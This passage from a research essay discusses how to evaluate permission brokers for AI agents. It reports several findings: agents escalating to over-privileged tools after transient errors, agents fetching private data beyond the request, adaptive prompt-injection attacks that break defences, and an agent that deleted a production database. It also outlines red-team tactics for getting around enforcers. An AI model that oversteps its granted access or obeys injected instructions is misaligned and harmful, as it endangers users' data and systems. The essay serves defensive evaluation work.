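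A follow-up shows how the benchmark's main measure can mislead. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, labelled each tool with its privilege level. For the large model Qwen3.5-397B, over-privileged choices fell from 38.4% to 19.1%, but most of the improvement was only a delay. The model tried all three ordinary tools, got three temporary errors and then used a powerful tool, which the benchmark does not count. Retrying any ordinary tool would have worked.

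Parkinson and colleagues therefore also counted "safe completion", the share of scenarios that the agent finished without using any powerful tool. For the same model, labels alone raised it only from 18.8% to 21.5%, while labels combined with an instruction to use the least privilege raised it to 51.1%. An agent can also have a low rate of over-privileged choices because it gives up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 1.5% without labels but completed 19.9% of the scenarios, usually because it stopped and reported the errors.

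As a control, the study used labels that gave each tool's response time instead of its privilege. These labels did not reduce over-privileged choices for any of the eight models, so the effect came from the information about privilege, not from the extra text.

*OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents access private data they don't need. An agent asked to "check my balance" needs only one look-up, but it may also fetch the user's transactions and card details. The paper tested seven models on 720 requests in areas such as banking and healthcare. The models called 1.18 to 2.39 times as many tools as a literal reading of the request required. They stayed close to the minimum for precise requests but called 2.7 times as many tools as necessary for vague ones. DeepSeek-v3 had the lowest ratio, but it also missed more of the tools it needed than any other model.

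An exact list of permitted tools in the prompt almost eliminated the unneeded calls. When the list included extra tools, agents used them roughly in proportion to their number. This is a good argument for precise grants, because it suggests that agents will use spare permissions even when nobody tricks them. The list was only an instruction, though, and the researchers knew the right answer for every request, which a real broker does not.

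Asking the models to justify each planned call slightly increased unneeded access to personal data. Unneeded access fell by 36% when the models were asked to remove calls they could not justify, and by 43% when they also had to write the justifications first. A broker that asks an agent for reasons therefore also needs to reject calls that are poorly justified.

Some of the extra calls may have been welcome. People who rated 340 of them judged 71.2% unwanted, 17.0% neutral and 11.8% wanted. When the request was vague, they judged 15.6% wanted. A strict literal standard makes the benchmark easy to score, but it counts some reasonable help as a mistake.

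### One experiment with five designs

A convincing experiment would use the same model, tasks and attacks throughout and change only the permissions. It would compare oracle-only, read-only, static, per-task and revisable designs, using an agent with every permission as the baseline. *Permission Denied*, which tests coding agents under increasingly strict policies, is a partial precedent. AuthBench, the benchmark from *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, is another useful starting point. It has 120 terminal tasks with human-reviewed permission labels, and programs that check whether the task succeeded and whether an attack did, so it could measure both how well the granted permissions fit a task and the resulting harm on the same tasks.

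The experiment should include three kinds of task and report them separately, because each suits a different design. An inbox summary suits an oracle, routine refunds suit static rules, and a request to do whatever Alice's email asks suits a revisable grant. The static rules should be written by someone competent who has time to do it well but has not seen the test tasks.

Researchers should also loosen or tighten each design until agents complete about the same share of tasks, and then compare the harm. Suppose agents complete 90% of tasks and cause harm in 6% under one design, but complete 45% and cause harm in 3% under a stricter one. The stricter design halves the harm, but so would cancelling half the tasks at random. If good static rules did as well as per-task grants when completion rates were about equal, a company would have no safety reason to pay for a broker.

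In the oracle-only and read-only designs, people carry out the answers, so any measure of utility has to include their performance. Volunteers could make the refund themselves through a simulated bank while researchers record how long they take, how many wrong payments they make and how many tasks they abandon. This would provide the direct comparison between an oracle and a broker that is still missing.

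Researchers should also apply Sapien's hijacked-agent analysis to each design and report the result beside the ordinary attack success rate. For an oracle, the equivalent is to assume the attacker chooses the answer and count how often people act on it.

### Attackers who adapt

Attackers in the experiment need the chance to learn from failure. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) found that fixed planted instructions succeeded on only 0.49–4.00% of web tasks against seven recent agents. When an automated attacker could revise its instructions and make up to 64 attempts per task, it succeeded on 30.66% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% against GPT-5.5, and between 78.81% and 95.41% against the other five.

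The attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded 40.57% of the time when they only had to change its answer, but 7.90% when they had to change something in an application. Permission limits apply mainly to attacks that change something in an application, so pooling the two kinds in an experiment could hide a real benefit or make a broker seem to provide protection that it does not.

Defences, like undefended models, are more vulnerable when attackers adapt. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that attacks rarely succeeded against some defences in fixed tests, but succeeded up to 50% of the time once attackers adapted. That figure comes from one small model and 40 cases chosen for their vulnerability. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker eventually broke every defence that relied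 on the model to protect itself. The only defence that held was a filter written in ordinary code, which leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

This is encouraging for enforcers, which are also ordinary code. But the filter only had to keep a few planted secrets out of the model's replies. An equally reliable enforcer would still allow a theft if the broker's grant permitted it.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) recommends telling human testers about every defence in the system. For a broker, that means giving them the policy language, the prompts and examples of past grants. The testers could then try to mislead the agent, slip text into the task description, persuade whoever approves changes, or find a route around the enforcer. They should have the same time and number of attempts against each design, and the developers should not see the attacks beforehand. Even then, failed attacks do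 not prove that a defence cannot be broken.

### Accidents and layers

Some of the tasks should go wrong without an attacker. Researchers could make tools fail temporarily (as ToolPrivBench does), give the agent vague requests (as OverAct does), or leave an old credential where the agent might find it. Such a credential reportedly led to an accident in April 2026, when a coding agent deleted a company's production database and backups, according to the founder's account in DZone's *Designing Safe Agent Permissions*.

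The score should weight incidents by the damage they cause, so that deleting a database counts for more than opening the wrong file. Sharma and colleagues' weights are one option. Their ranking of the defences stayed broadly similar under other weights that increased with harm, but it changed most when every incident counted equally. A report should therefore include the number of incidents of each kind as well as any weighted total.

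Researchers should remove each layer of a broker in turn to find out which ones prevent harm. Sidik and Rokach removed layers from AgentWarden this way, but instead of harm they measured the ratio of tools used to tools granted and the share of calls blocked. Removing the component that checks calls hardly changed the ratio, although they regard it as the only part that stops dangerous calls from running. Repeating the test with harm as the outcome would be much more informative.

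Removing one layer at a time can make a useful layer look worthless. If the static ceiling and the per-task grant would both stop a £500 transfer, removing one leaves the other to block it. The evaluation should therefore also test each layer alone. A system that hides tools, checks arguments, revises grants and has a reviewer needs ten versions: the full system, four with one layer missing, four with only one layer, and one with none.

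A useful control would be a sham broker that removes the same number of unneeded tools as the real broker but chooses them at random. If the sham broker did just as well, the real broker's benefit would come from shortening the list, not from its judgment about which tools were risky.

### Approvals and workarounds in real use

A laboratory test cannot predict how people will treat a broker that slows them down. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that the field has no agreed criteria for judging these systems, and recommends measuring wrongly refused calls, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. Companies could collect this data by randomly assigning some teams to a broker and others to static rules.

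Approval records should include how often people approve requests, how long they take and whether they catch dangerous requests that researchers have planted. Automatic approvers need the same tests. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that Anthropic's permission checker missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent went too far. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

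Workarounds are harder to record because they happen outside the broker. An employee tired of refusals might paste a personal key into the agent's instructions, ask an administrator for a permanent exception, or do the work with another agent that has no broker. Researchers could look for workarounds by comparing the services' logs with the broker's, since a call that appears only in a service's log bypassed the enforcer. They should also check how the grants change over several months, in case exceptions accumulate until everyone has broad access again.

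Serious accidents may be too rare to compare directly. To show at 95% confidence that they happen in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, a company would need about 30,000 tasks without one. Blocked calls are much more common, but somebody has to check whether each one would have done harm. In a batch of 500 tasks, AgentWarden blocked 117 of 447 calls, and about 22 of the blocked calls were harmless attempts to write files.
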